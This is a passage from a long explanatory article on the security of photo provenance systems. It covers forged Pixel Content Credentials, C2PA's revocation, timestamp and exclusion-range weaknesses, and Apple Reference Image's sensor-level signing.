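| A physical attack | A skilled person with the phone in hand | Low, according to Buchanan | Not on Pixels as of August 2026, but one did on a Samsung model |

Prizes at the October contest give some idea of what a remote attack is worth. Exploits for the Pixel 10 earned $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). If the three successful teams account for the whole sum, they averaged almost $190,000 each. A forger does not need to pay that much, because breaking into a phone in hand is much easier than breaking into a stranger's remotely. Using a stranger's phone would usually offer little advantage anyway. Google's certificates do not name the photographer,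 so a forgery from a victim's phone looks no more credible than one from a phone bought second-hand.

Several people on Hacker News thought the danger was exaggerated. One argued that very few users would ever break into their own phone to sign a fake, and another guessed that Content Credentials would still defeat 99.9% of malicious users. A commenter who was evidently Buchanan himself replied that most forgers wouldn't have to break into a phone, because somebody could run a website that used a few compromised phones to sign pictures for anyone who uploaded them. He added that he had thought it unnecessary to run such a service but might reconsider.

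The 99.9% figure is a guess, and it ignores how much harm different people could do. Most people who post AI pictures for fun won't bother, but they do little damage. Another Hacker News commenter described an advertising agency that relies on C2PA records to recover money from any supplier who secretly delivers AI work to a client who has refused it. Such a supplier has a contract at stake and could easily afford a phone.

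Breaking into the phone gives a forger some advantages over photographing a screen, which anyone can already do without an exploit. The signed file can be an exact copy of the AI image, without glare or loss of detail. It also avoids any test that looks for signs of a screen, because the image never passes through the lens. YouTube, in its help text, expects camera makers to keep developing such tests, but they would not have caught these forgeries.

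### The response from Google and C2PA

Google's only visible reaction came on the day of publication, when the "Captured with a camera" label disappeared from Buchanan's video. He assumed somebody had removed it by hand, and he linked to another video instead.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor C2PA appears to have responded to him publicly. There is no public sign that Google has revoked certificates or changed how it issues them, or that C2PA has revised its Level 2 requirements. Google may have tightened its server checks without announcing it.

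In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published on 2 October, Buchanan (2026) presented another image that still passed the checking tools. It was signed on 28 August, three days after the disclosure, so either Google's server was still certifying his phone or the phone had certificates left over from before. The result is weaker evidence of whether Google later revoked the certificate, because many validators had kept accepting Nikon's certificates after they were revoked.

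Meanwhile, Google made Content Credentials visible to more people. On 2 September, eight days after the disclosure, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google's messaging app could now display them for supported photos, videos and audio. The app shows a file's recorded history without labelling the content real or fake, but someone who reads that a camera took the picture will probably conclude that it is real.

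C2PA's silence is harder to excuse, because it publishes its list of conforming products to give the public confidence in their security. An assurance level measures whether a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour, and the forged image showed a case where they did not. A short statement on whether the affected phones still deserved their level would have helped newsrooms that check credentials.

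### Honest Pixel owners

Pixel owners have so far fared better than Nikon's customers, because their existing photos still validate and the app still signs new ones. But if someone disputes a picture, its owner can no longer use the credential to show that the phone was uncompromised when it signed, since a compromised phone could have produced the same credential.

Because Google protects privacy by signing each Pixel photo with a single-use key, it can revoke the certificate on an exposed forgery without affecting any other picture. But investigators can't use the keys to link that photo to the forger's others, so they would have to discover each forgery separately. The only quick alternative is to distrust a whole group at once, such as everything that certain models signed during the weeks when a public exploit worked. Honest owners would then lose their credentials along with the forgers,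 as they did with the Z6 III.

Lynch and Hanna explained that Google wants people to stop sorting media into "AI" and "not AI" and instead sort it by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made. They cited research showing that when only synthetic media is labeled, people wrongly believe that everything unlabeled is real. Google's approach is sensible as long as the proof is good, but it makes a forged photo more harmful because the photo lands in the group that viewers have learned to trust. A commenter on Hacker News argued that a badge that is almost always right is more dangerous for that reason.

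Stricter attestation would reduce forgeries, but it would also exclude some honest users. If Google required the newest patches, a phone that no longer receives updates could not sign its photos. Its owner may be the kind of unknown witness who most needs a credential.

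## Revocation, timestamps and unsigned bytes in C2PA

Even a prompt revocation helps only if validators act on it, and a camera maker controls few of them. After Horshack's discovery, Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, but other sites still accepted his pictures, as heise reported. The C2PA specification requires little of those sites when a signer is compromised.

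*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is the most detailed public study of the problem. Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz, Alan Sherman, Edward Zieglar and seven colleagues published it in April 2026 and revised it in June. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Zieglar is at the US National Security Agency, and Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor, has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. The researchers call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

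### Five security goals

The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators, version 0.1 of the conformance programme and the camera in Google's Pixel 10. A summary for policymakers extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

The work included a formal analysis, which the team says was the first for C2PA. The researchers modeled the exchange between signer and validator mathematically and analyzed the model with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The program models an adversary who can intercept, alter and invent messages but can't break the cryptography. It starts from what one honest party has seen and searches for every essentially different way the exchange could have gone. This can show, for example, whether a real signer must have signed exactly those assertions if a validator has accepted a claim.

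C2PA protected the assertions but not the trusted timestamp, which is a signed statement from an independent server that the signature existed by a given time. A validator could accept a different timestamp from the one the signer had obtained.

The researchers judged the whole system against five goals. C2PA claims the first two, and the researchers added the other three because they think any provenance system needs them.

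| Goal | What a conforming validator should do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the Content Credential | Some validators accept compromised certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to bytes outside the exclusion ranges | Some validators accept compromised certificates |
| Timestamp agreement | Arrive at the same timestamp as the signer | Other people can replace the timestamp |
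| Validator consistency | Agree with other validators that use the same version and trust lists | Optional checks and missing version information |
| Strong file integrity | Detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata | Exclusion ranges |

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA achieves none of the five. This sounds harsher than the formal result, and in a notice for a February 2026 talk the same researchers had written that C2PA does make assertions tamper-evident. Whether it does depends on who can use the key. If only the rightful signer can use it, nobody can alter a claim unnoticed. Someone with a compromised key can alter the file and sign it again, and a validator that ignores revocation will accept the new signature. It is reasonable to count this against C2PA, since keys do leak, but the signature scheme itself was not broken.

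C2PA states in its specification that trusted timestamps let a validator determine indefinitely whether a signer's certificate was valid and unrevoked at signing. This is only true if the timestamp is the right one, so C2PA would have a weak defence if it objected that ensuring this was never its goal. The same objection has more force for strong file integrity, because a signature can't cover every byte of a file that contains it.

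### Why a validator may skip the revocation check

APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that an authority can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed record of the certificates it has revoked. A validator downloads the list and checks whether the certificate is on it. Alternatively, the authority can run a server that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to answer queries about one certificate at a time.

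C2PA chose OCSP and forbade revocation lists, citing their size. Software would have to download a complete list for every authority it encountered, and a list could be too large to embed in a photograph.

However, OCSP reduces privacy. The server's operator can see that someone at a particular internet address is examining a file signed with a particular certificate. This reveals little if a press camera has signed thousands of pictures with the same certificate. But each Pixel certificate is used for a single photo, so the query identifies the photo. That could be dangerous for a journalist checking a leaked picture. C2PA therefore made the online query optional. A validator that skips it must record an informational code, but the file can still pass.

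Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA got this backwards, because lists protect privacy much better than OCSP. They are right about privacy, since with a list the authority sees only that someone downloaded it, and the lookup takes place on the viewer's own machine. Size is a fair concern for single-use certificates, because withdrawing trust from a million Pixel photos would take a million entries. At roughly 40 bytes each, the list would be 40 megabytes, which is a lot to download to check one photo but manageable for a newsroom that downloads it once a day.

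Existing validators already expose a good deal of information about their users. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reviews the evidence from the Maryland team. Websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file, its metadata, the user's IP address and the exact time. Even a tool that validates on the user's device contacted a server every minute during a session. Skipping the OCSP query gives users very little privacy when the website already has the file. The website could send the query itself, and the authority would see only the website's address.

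A camera can also check with the certificate authority that its own certificate hasn't been revoked just before it signs, so that validators don't have to. It then embeds the authority's signed response in the file and obtains a trusted timestamp. In its implementation guidance, C2PA "strongly recommends" this to makers because it lets a validator work offline. However, the camera must be online when it signs.

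When checks are optional, conforming tools can disagree about the same file, as they did about the AI image that Horshack signed with his Nikon. The Adobe validator still accepted the image after the revocation, while a second conforming tool that Golaszewski and colleagues tried, Verifieddit, reported the signature as invalid. Verifieddit gave the better answer, but a user who tried both tools couldn't have known that, because neither mentioned the revocation. Verifieddit may even have rejected the file for an unrelated reason.

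### One certificate over a year

A validator that finds a revoked certificate must still decide how to treat pictures signed before the problem that led to the revocation.

Take an invented example, a press camera whose certificate runs from 1 January to 31 December. A thief copies the signing key on 1 June. The maker discovers the theft a month later, and the authority revokes the certificate on 1 July. Four pictures have signatures from this key:

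- Picture A is genuine. The camera signed it on 10 March and obtained a trusted timestamp the same day.
- Picture B is genuine and also dates from 10 March, but the camera was offline and got no timestamp.
- Picture C is a forgery. The thief signed it on 15 June and obtained a timestamp that day.
- Picture D is a forgery that the thief signed on 10 August but dated 10 March. It has no timestamp, because an honest server would have given the August date.

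In September, a newsroom receives all four. The outcome depends on the rule its validator follows:

| Rule | A (genuine) | B (genuine) | C (forged) | D (forged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore revocation | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Reject everything from a revoked certificate | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Require a timestamp from before the revocation | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
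| Require a timestamp from before the theft | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Only the time-based rules accept at least one authentic picture and also reject at least one forgery. Every rule that rejects the forged picture D also rejects the authentic picture B, because the only date in either file comes from the signer, and anyone with the key can write "10 March".

A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) describes the general principle. Validators look for the earliest time at which a signature provably existed, and a later revocation does not invalidate the signature.

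The last rule gives the best result, but it requires knowing when the theft happened. No date would have helped in Nikon's case, because the fault was there from the first day. Investigators may also need longer to find the date than the maker can safely wait. C2PA advises makers to revoke keys as soon as they suspect a compromise, and APNIC points out that revocation is normally irreversible. But C2PA's rules recognise a temporary hold, after which the authority can declare the certificate good again.

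C2PA's approach is closest to the third rule, with the authority supplying the time of revocation. If the authority backdated that time to 1 June, the validator could in principle catch picture C as well. But suppose C contains an embedded OCSP response from 15 June, which shows the certificate as good because nobody had reported the theft yet. Under version 2.2, a validator that finds a suitable response in the file treats the certificate as unrevoked at signing and makes no online query. Embedding the response best protects genuine pictures and viewers' privacy, but it also lets forgeries made before the theft was reported pass the revocation check.

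Picture A could also be rejected. When a validator queries the server online and the answer reports a revocation, version 2.2 allows it to accept the picture only if the timestamp falls within the period the answer covers and predates the revocation. An answer issued in September normally covers a short period in September, so a programmer who followed the text literally would reject A, whose timestamp is from March. The parallel rule for embedded answers explicitly allows earlier timestamps, which suggests a drafting mistake that two programmers could easily resolve differently.

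Under the IETF draft, a signer can avoid much of this by using each key only once. A later thief then has no key to reuse, and most of these certificates no longer need revocation. This works against copied keys, but not against an intruder who controls a Pixel phone. A forgery timestamped in August would satisfy the third rule even if Google revoked the signing certificate in September, unless Google backdated the revocation.

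### Replaced timestamps and expired credentials

Picture A survives because of its timestamp, but the timestamp is only loosely attached to the file. The timestamp server signs the hash of the camera's signature $s$ together with the time $t$:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{server}}\big(H(s),\,t\big).$$

The timestamp $\tau$ can't exist until the camera has produced $s$, so $s$ can't cover $\tau$. A timestamp with a different $t$ would fit the same signature equally well. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the timestamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

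If the server is honest, a replacement timestamp can only be later than the original, so a forger can't use one to make picture D look old. But if somebody replaces the March timestamp on A, a genuine picture, with one from August, A seems to date from after the revocation, and a careful validator rejects it. In the notice for their talk, the researchers warned that competing timestamps let an adversary cast doubt on a claim's provenance.

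Relying on a C2PA timestamp means assuming that the server that issued it is honest, but C2PA doesn't require a validator to check whether the server's certificate has been revoked. The Pixel 10 may not use an outside server at all, because Google lets the phone produce its own trusted timestamps. Buchanan had not tested this arrangement but was "highly sceptical" of it. If someone in control of the phone could also influence its clock, the timestamp would give no more assurance than the signature alone.

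Golaszewski and colleagues propose placing timestamped assertions inside the material that the signer signs, so that nobody could change the time without breaking the signature. However, a timestamp inside the claim must exist before the signature does, so it can give only the earliest possible time of signing. To accept picture A despite a July revocation, a validator needs the latest possible time, which has to come from a timestamp on the finished signature. A camera would therefore need both kinds of timestamp.

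A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, even if nobody has stolen the key. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a pilot programme. The image passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They compare this lifespan with American retention periods of 22 months for election records, 25 months for some financial records and two years for political advertisements. The C2PA specification's own example, however, describes a camera's manifest as valid indefinitely.

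A picture taken by an offline camera can be timestamped later, which would keep picture B valid if the timestamp was added before the theft. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends using a "Time-Stamp Manifest" to do this. However, version 2.2 of the specification replaced that feature with another method and instructs validators not to read the manifest. A maker who followed the guidance could therefore produce timestamps that a newer validator would ignore.

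### Which bytes the signature leaves out

A timestamp on a signature dates the picture only if the signature covers the picture, and C2PA lets signers exclude parts of a file from the signature.

Some bytes have to be left out of the hash because the manifest sits inside the file, and a hash of the whole file would have to include the signature that depends on that hash. In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data, and its final size isn't known until after signing. PNG files have built-in checksums that software must correct after embedding the signature. C2PA considered listing the parts that a signature covers instead of the parts it leaves out, but rejected this after finding attacks that would let someone add content and change the picture without affecting the hash.

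A maker may also choose to leave ordinary metadata unsigned, including the location, so that a photographer can delete it later without invalidating the picture. This helps photographers protect a source they photographed at home, but it also lets a stranger replace the location unnoticed. Golaszewski and colleagues took a picture with a Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the location unsigned, and then changed the location to a false one. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

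C2PA's rules do not treat unsigned metadata as a statement by the signer. Few viewers will realize this when they see a location next to a valid signature. A validator could at least label the location as unsigned, or leave it out.

The researchers would sign everything and handle deletions with additional signatures. C2PA already allows something similar. Later software can blank out a signed assertion and add a new manifest recording the deletion, so a viewer would know that something was missing. But the software needs its own certificate, whereas anyone can delete ordinary metadata with a free tool.

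In the Pixel example, an outsider exploited a gap that an honest signer had left. Buchanan showed in October 2026 that a dishonest signer can deliberately create a much larger one. He had photographed a lottery ticket on 28 August and obtained a valid signature and trusted timestamp hours before the EuroMillions draw, but the signature covered none of the picture. After the draw, he edited in the winning numbers. The signature and timestamp remained valid, and none of the validators he could find reported anything unusual.

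The timestamp server worked correctly, since the signature did exist before the draw, but its timestamp provided no evidence about the picture. This undermines even the strictest rule in the example above, because a timestamp from March would no longer show that the picture existed in March.

Buchanan acknowledges that Krawetz had already listed large exclusion ranges among C2PA's flaws in June 2025. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify, for each file format, exactly which parts a signer may leave unsigned, and require validators to enforce those limits. He notes that a completely unsigned picture is trivial to detect. Whether a small unsigned gap is harmless is harder to tell, because in some files a small change can alter the appearance of the whole image.

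Version 2.2 already contained a coarser form of this rule, which required validators to reject a file if the excluded parts held anything except the manifest, padding and permitted metadata. The lottery ticket should have failed that test, so either the validators did not enforce the rule or C2PA has since loosened it. Buchanan, who linked to version 2.4, described the exclusions as "arbitrary".

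### What certification checks

C2PA's conformance programme ought to catch validators that ignore such rules, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues, it relies largely on what makers report about their own products. They say that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. This seems inconsistent with the "conformance and security evaluation" that C2PA describes in its FAQs. The researchers studied an early version of the programme, which C2PA may have since tightened, but they repeated the criticism in their April 2026 summary.

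The neglect of validators is odd, given how much attention C2PA pays to signers. A bad validator can accept false credentials from anyone, whereas a bad signer only puts them on its own files.

Testing alone would not make validators agree, because the specification leaves them a lot of freedom. A validator only has to support one version. Under version 2.2, if it finds an element from a version it doesn't support, it may either ignore the element and continue or treat the whole manifest as being of unknown provenance. Signers are supposed to declare which version they used, but the specification doesn't define how, and the researchers found claims without this information. A photo editor could therefore get conflicting results from two products that both conform to the specification.

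### Repairs and C2PA's response

Strict revocation checks would be the most useful repair, and probably the quickest. C2PA could require them without changing any camera, and they would apply to pictures already in circulation. C2PA would also have to decide what a validator should do if the authority's server doesn't answer, which version 2.2 treats as informational too. Showing a "revocation status unknown" message would be better than rejecting every picture during an outage, which would be unfair to honest photographers, or passing them silently, which would let anyone who can block the connection defeat the check.

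Better privacy for signers could make revocation harder. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin notes that Google, as the issuer, can still recognise each of its single-use certificates. McCollum reports that the Maryland team found even viewers can sometimes link two photos through other metadata. Paquin's prototype replaces the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that a trusted authority issued a valid certificate, without revealing which one. This would help a whistleblower, but if the authority later revoked the certificate, a viewer would have no serial number to look up, so the design would need another way to withdraw trust from the picture.

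According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, which appeared in January 2026, adopted a few of the Maryland team's suggestions. The researchers had criticised the first Pixel 10 software for leaving camera metadata out of its signed claims, so this is probably one of the things Google improved, although the Pixel 10 Pro's location was still unsigned in their test. C2PA highlighted live video and additional file types when it announced version 2.3.

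Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, according to the researchers, addressed none of the remaining concerns. C2PA does not appear to have answered their paper publicly by early December. Buchanan's lottery ticket passed validation about six months after version 2.4 came out.

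## Apple Reference Image and a sensor that signs

On 9 September 2026, two weeks after Buchanan published his forged Pixel photo, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a camera mode designed to work even if an intruder already controls the phone's software. The image sensor signs the pixels before the rest of the phone receives them.

The mode works with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max, and owners have to switch it on. The phones went on sale on 18 September. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* that at launch the feature was unavailable in China and iPhones in the EU could not take reference images.

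Apple (2026) set three requirements for a reference image in its design paper of 15 September. First, the image must faithfully show what the sensor captured. Second, it must stay trustworthy even if somebody tampers with the sensor or jailbreaks the phone (removes its software restrictions), and Apple must be able to revoke any fraudulent image that gets through. Third, outsiders must be unable to tell whether two images came from the same phone.

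### From the factory to the finished image

A camera sensor generates a key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and it never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key, according to Gregory, whom the company briefed before the launch. The factory also records which Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, is in the same phone as each sensor.

To take a reference image, the phone restarts the sensor in a restricted mode that prevents the sensor's own firmware from changing the pixel data. The sensor signs the data immediately after capture, together with its own metadata and a recent time token. Only then does the operating system receive the pixels. A few facts about the shot, such as the digital zoom and focal length, come from outside the sensor, so the Secure Enclave adds a second signature that covers them. Leaving out some bookkeeping,

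$$\sigma_S = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_S}(P, m, \tau_0), \qquad \sigma_E = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_E}(\sigma_S, m'),$$

where $P$ is the pixel data, $m$ the sensor's metadata, $\tau_0$ the time token and $m'$ the metadata from elsewhere in the phone. The keys $sk_S$ and $sk_E$ belong to the sensor and the Secure Enclave.

The secure chip in a Pixel signs whatever Android passes to it. An iPhone's sensor instead signs the image data before the operating system receives it, and an intruder who controls the operating system should have no way to make the sensor sign different data. Nikon's flaw would not occur either, because the phone can't blend in another frame before the sensor signs.

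Apple says that the metadata from outside the sensor cannot alter the pixels. But if an intruder managed to supply a false zoom setting, the finished image might be a misleading crop of a real scene, even though the sensor had recorded everything in it.

The phone saves the signed data as what Apple calls a secure digital negative, alongside an ordinary photo that the owner can edit. Software must process the negative before it can be viewed as a picture. Each point on a camera sensor normally records only one colour, so the software estimates the other two (demosaicing), then adjusts the tones and compresses the result. These steps change the pixels, so the sensor's signature can't cover the finished picture.

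Apple does this work on Private Cloud Compute, servers it designed so that no one, including Apple, can see the data they process. If the owner chooses to develop a negative, the phone uploads it. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, whether the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and whether Apple has approved the software handling the image. A neural network also scores the raw data for signs of fraud. The servers then produce a JPEG, and Apple's signing service adds a signature common to all reference images.

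The owner can compare the two versions in the Photos app. A person erased from the ordinary photo still appears in the reference image. Apple (2026) also lets other apps display reference images, but only on its own operating systems, so at launch a picture editor without an Apple device could not check one.

### When was the picture taken?

C2PA cameras normally obtain a timestamp only on the finished signature. Apple also puts one inside the signed data.

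The iPhone regularly requests a time token from Apple's timestamp service and keeps the most recent one. The sensor includes this token in the data it signs, so it must have signed after the service issued the token. After capture, the phone requests a second token for the signed data, which must have existed by then. The picture was taken between the times on the two tokens.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture at 14:11 on 10 October 2026. The times below are invented, except for the date in the last row.

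| Situation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone is online | 14:02 | 14:12 | 10 minutes |
| The phone is offline from 09:00 to 19:30 | 08:50 | 19:31 | 10 hours 41 minutes |
| As above, and Apple can't verify the earlier token | 31 March 2026 | 19:31 | More than six months |

*Apple Reference Image* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that the date in the last row is a fixed value that Apple substitutes because the feature did not exist before then. For anyone who bought the phone in a shop, the real lower bound is 18 September.

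Apple says that phones receive a new token every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on the network. If the tokens came at exactly regular intervals, the latest one would on average be 7.5 minutes old when somebody took a picture. With irregular intervals it is older, because a picture is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For an interval of length $T$, the average age is

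$$\frac{E[T^2]}{2\,E[T]}.$$

If half the intervals lasted 5 minutes and half lasted 25, the mean would still be 15, but the average age would be $325/30$, or about 10.8 minutes. This is precise enough for most news pictures. Coverage of a war or disaster, where the network often fails, will look more like the second row.

An intruder who controls the phone can widen the time window by blocking tokens, but can't make it exclude the true time as long as the sensor's key and Apple's timestamp service are uncompromised. Someone could still photograph an intact street in the morning, keep the phone offline, and claim in the evening that the picture was taken after an afternoon air strike. The window would rule out a picture from last year, which is a common kind of fake, but to catch this one an editor would have to notice that the window also included the morning.

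Buchanan's lottery ticket trick should fail here, because the owner cannot leave the picture out of what the sensor signs.

### Revoking an image without naming the photographer

A finished reference image includes no certificate for the photographer or the phone. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's aim of avoiding even an implicit public link between photos from the same sensor. The phone also requests time tokens through Oblivious HTTP, a relay system that hides its internet address from the timestamp service.

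Apple can still revoke a single image or everything that a particular sensor produced. The clearest account of this is a privacy notice in a test version of iOS, described in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026). The phone sends the raw image, the sensor's signatures and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers to the servers, which give the image its own ID. Apple itself receives sensor data, a hash and the result of the check, but not the raw photo. It can then withdraw past approvals for a suspect sensor and refuse new ones without knowing what the pictures show.

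Revoking by sensor is a good compromise between withdrawing every certificate, as Nikon did, and revoking one photo at a time, as Google can. If someone ran a forgery website with a few compromised iPhones, Apple could invalidate all of the site's output once it had identified the sensors. A flaw in the sensor's design would be much worse, since Apple might have to distrust every iPhone 18 Pro.

To revoke by sensor, Apple must keep some record of which images came from which sensor, so its privacy promise concerns what "an outside observer" can determine. Apple may also know who bought a phone or whose account is on it. A photographer who fears a government with influence over Apple therefore has to trust the company to keep that information separate from its sensor records. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, according to InfoQ's *Apple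 Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

Revocation could leak information. If Apple withdrew forty images at the same time, anyone watching could guess that they came from one sensor. This would hardly matter to a forger, but it would expose an honest photographer whose sensor Apple had flagged by mistake.

### Signing in the phone's processor instead

*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposed a plan similar to Apple's for protecting a picture from the sensor onwards, eleven months earlier. In most devices, the connection that carries pixels from the sensor to the main processor is neither encrypted nor authenticated. Someone with access to the hardware can therefore feed in an outside video, and the phone will treat it as the view from its own camera. A C2PA app on that phone would sign the video without detecting the substitution, a situation Jang calls "garbage in, gospel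 out".

In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame, adds a message authentication code, a short tag that reveals any change, and numbers the frames so that nobody can reinsert an old one. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body, had independently standardised similar protections, mainly for car cameras. Those protections stop at the processor, so a car's processor can check images from its own camera, but someone who sees the picture later can't use them to verify it. Jang therefore uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the operating system, to develop the picture and sign it with a C2PA manifest.

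| | Jang's proposal | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the sensor's mark | The phone's own processor | Apple's servers |
| Where the picture is developed | An isolated part of the phone's processor | Private Cloud Compute |
| Whose key signs the finished picture | The phone's | Apple's |
| Network connection | Not needed for signing | Needed for developing |
| Effect of a break-in to the phone's protected processor | False pictures with valid signatures | False metadata, but no false pixels |

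The first row accounts for much of the difference. A message authentication code uses a secret that the sensor and the processor share, so nobody else can check it, and viewers have to rely on the processor to confirm that the pixels came from the sensor. Apple's sensor produces a full signature, which a distant server can check without relying on anything else in the phone. Apple's design therefore holds up considerably better when the phone is compromised.

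Jang's design would be more useful to an independent newsroom because the photographer would have a finished, signed file without any company's approval, and any C2PA validator could read it. However, the phone would sign every picture with the same key, so outsiders could connect all of a photographer's work.

Apple criticizes C2PA in general for tying a picture to the public identity of a device or person. The criticism applies to Jang's proposal but not to the Pixel, which uses single-use keys to prevent that link.

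### Photographs of screens and a private fraud check

Gregory had long been asking for such a feature. About fifteen years ago, he and colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, began building their own tools for trustworthy capture because people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They later approached large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but found that they were too early. He has also worked on the assessment of possible harms for C2PA, the rival system.

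He calls Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. He also praises it because trust in the image doesn't depend on the photographer's identity, and because Apple has a robust way to respond when authentication fails. The system doesn't need location data, which many photographers in danger would rather not record.

However, the sensor will also sign a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen, as an ordinary signing camera would. InfoQ cites developers who raised this objection, and Rechsteiner says a reference image proves only where a recording came from.

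Apple's neural network may not catch a photo of a screen. According to TechSpot, it scores images on whether they have the characteristics expected of Apple's camera hardware. This is a sensible defence against someone who signs invented pixel data with a stolen sensor key, but a photo of a screen does come from Apple's camera hardware, so it could get an excellent score. Gregory points out that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the network also detects screens, although specialist capture apps have done so for some time.

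In January 2016, a reader commenting on *Automated image testing with Verified Pixel* suggested using a camera's distance detectors, so that a forger would have to sculpt a replica of the scene. Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject follows the same idea. If Apple adopted it, the company would have to protect the distance measurements as carefully as the pixels, because an intruder who controlled the phone could otherwise supply false ones.

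The digital negative might also help in a dispute, since an expert could search the raw data for traces of a screen that processing and compression would hide. But once the owner has developed a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and removes it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it, so a photojournalist would be wise to keep the negatives of important pictures. Handing over a negative also reveals the signatures of a particular phone, which the finished image was meant to conceal.

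Apple does not disclose how its fraud check works. Gregory finds this defensible because disclosure would help forgers evade the check. He also notes that the network keeps a running score for each sensor, and that Apple can revoke all of a sensor's images if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce.

The secrecy also harms honest users, who can't find out how often the check is wrong. A sensor with an unusual defect might drift too, and its owner could lose every reference image because of a score that nobody outside Apple can examine. Apple could let independent researchers measure the error rates under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Those results would give forgers little help, and courts could use them to decide how much weight to put on the score.

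### Trust in one company

Apple criticises C2PA because a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed by the viewer. Apple's own system is much less exposed to a compromised phone, but the viewer of a finished reference image can't check the sensor's signature either. The viewer can check only Apple's signature, which is Apple's statement that the image passed its servers' checks.

| What the viewer relies on | What could go wrong | What Apple could revoke |
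|---|---|---|
| One sensor's key | A forger signs invented pixel data with it | Every image from that sensor |
| Apple's factory records | A false entry makes a forger's key look like a sensor's | Images connected with the entry, once Apple finds it |
| Apple's timestamp service | Images get false time bounds | Images from the affected period |
| Private Cloud Compute | The servers approve data that they should reject | Images that the faulty software developed |
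| Apple's final signing key | A thief signs any picture, without a sensor or a server | Possibly every reference image |

None of these failures appears to have happened. Only the first would be limited to one phone. Theft of the final key would do the most damage because that key signs every reference image. Apple might still recover better than Nikon did. If it keeps a hash of every finished image, it could recognise the genuine ones and re-sign them with a new key.

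Apple offers some evidence that the servers can be trusted. Outside experts can inspect the code that develops the pictures, and the company records every production version of the server software in a public log that should reveal tampering. Most cloud companies allow less scrutiny than this.

In July 2026, before the launch, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that Apple had awarded a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Public code and a log therefore do not guarantee that the servers are free of serious flaws. The report concerned the servers' existing use for AI requests, and does not show that anyone could have forged a reference image.

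Apple (2026) has also published an outside auditor's report on its controls for provisioning these servers. The audit covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than four months before the feature went on sale. Auditing these controls is also different from trying to get a fake picture approved.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Apple Reference Image. This is only weak evidence that the system is secure. Horshack found Nikon's flaw within a week, but almost a year passed between Google's announcement and Buchanan's forgery, and Apple's sensor is probably a harder target than either. Until specialists have seriously tried to break it, newsrooms have to rely mainly on Apple's description, though it is unusually detailed.

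Relying on one company has advantages. Because Apple designs the sensor and the phone, runs the servers and writes the software that displays the result, it can require every viewer to check for revoked images. C2PA has not managed this with its many validators. But Apple also decides which countries get the feature and which sensors lose it, and a photographer with an undeveloped negative needs the service to still exist when somebody disputes the picture.

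### If the signature algorithm itself fails

Every forgery described so far used a real key that was stolen or misused. A signature scheme can also fail if someone finds a mathematical way to produce valid signatures without the private key.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms. Unlike a stolen credential, a broken algorithm would let a forger imitate any signer who used it, and replacing one key with another of the same kind would not help.

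Apple prepared for this possibility by combining two algorithms in its final signature. RSA-3072 is long established, and ML-DSA-87 is part of a post-quantum standard designed to withstand quantum computers. A forger would have to break both, as long as the viewing software requires both parts to verify. According to Rechsteiner, Apple said it knew of no other company with quantum-resistant protection for provenance.

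The precaution makes particular sense for photographs, which may serve as evidence decades later. A website can switch to a new algorithm and stop accepting the old one, but an old picture keeps its original signature. Once forgers can produce that kind of signature, the picture's owner needs separate proof that the signature existed before they could. A trusted timestamp could provide that proof, but only if the timestamp server had used an algorithm that was still secure.

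## Watermarks placed on the wrong images

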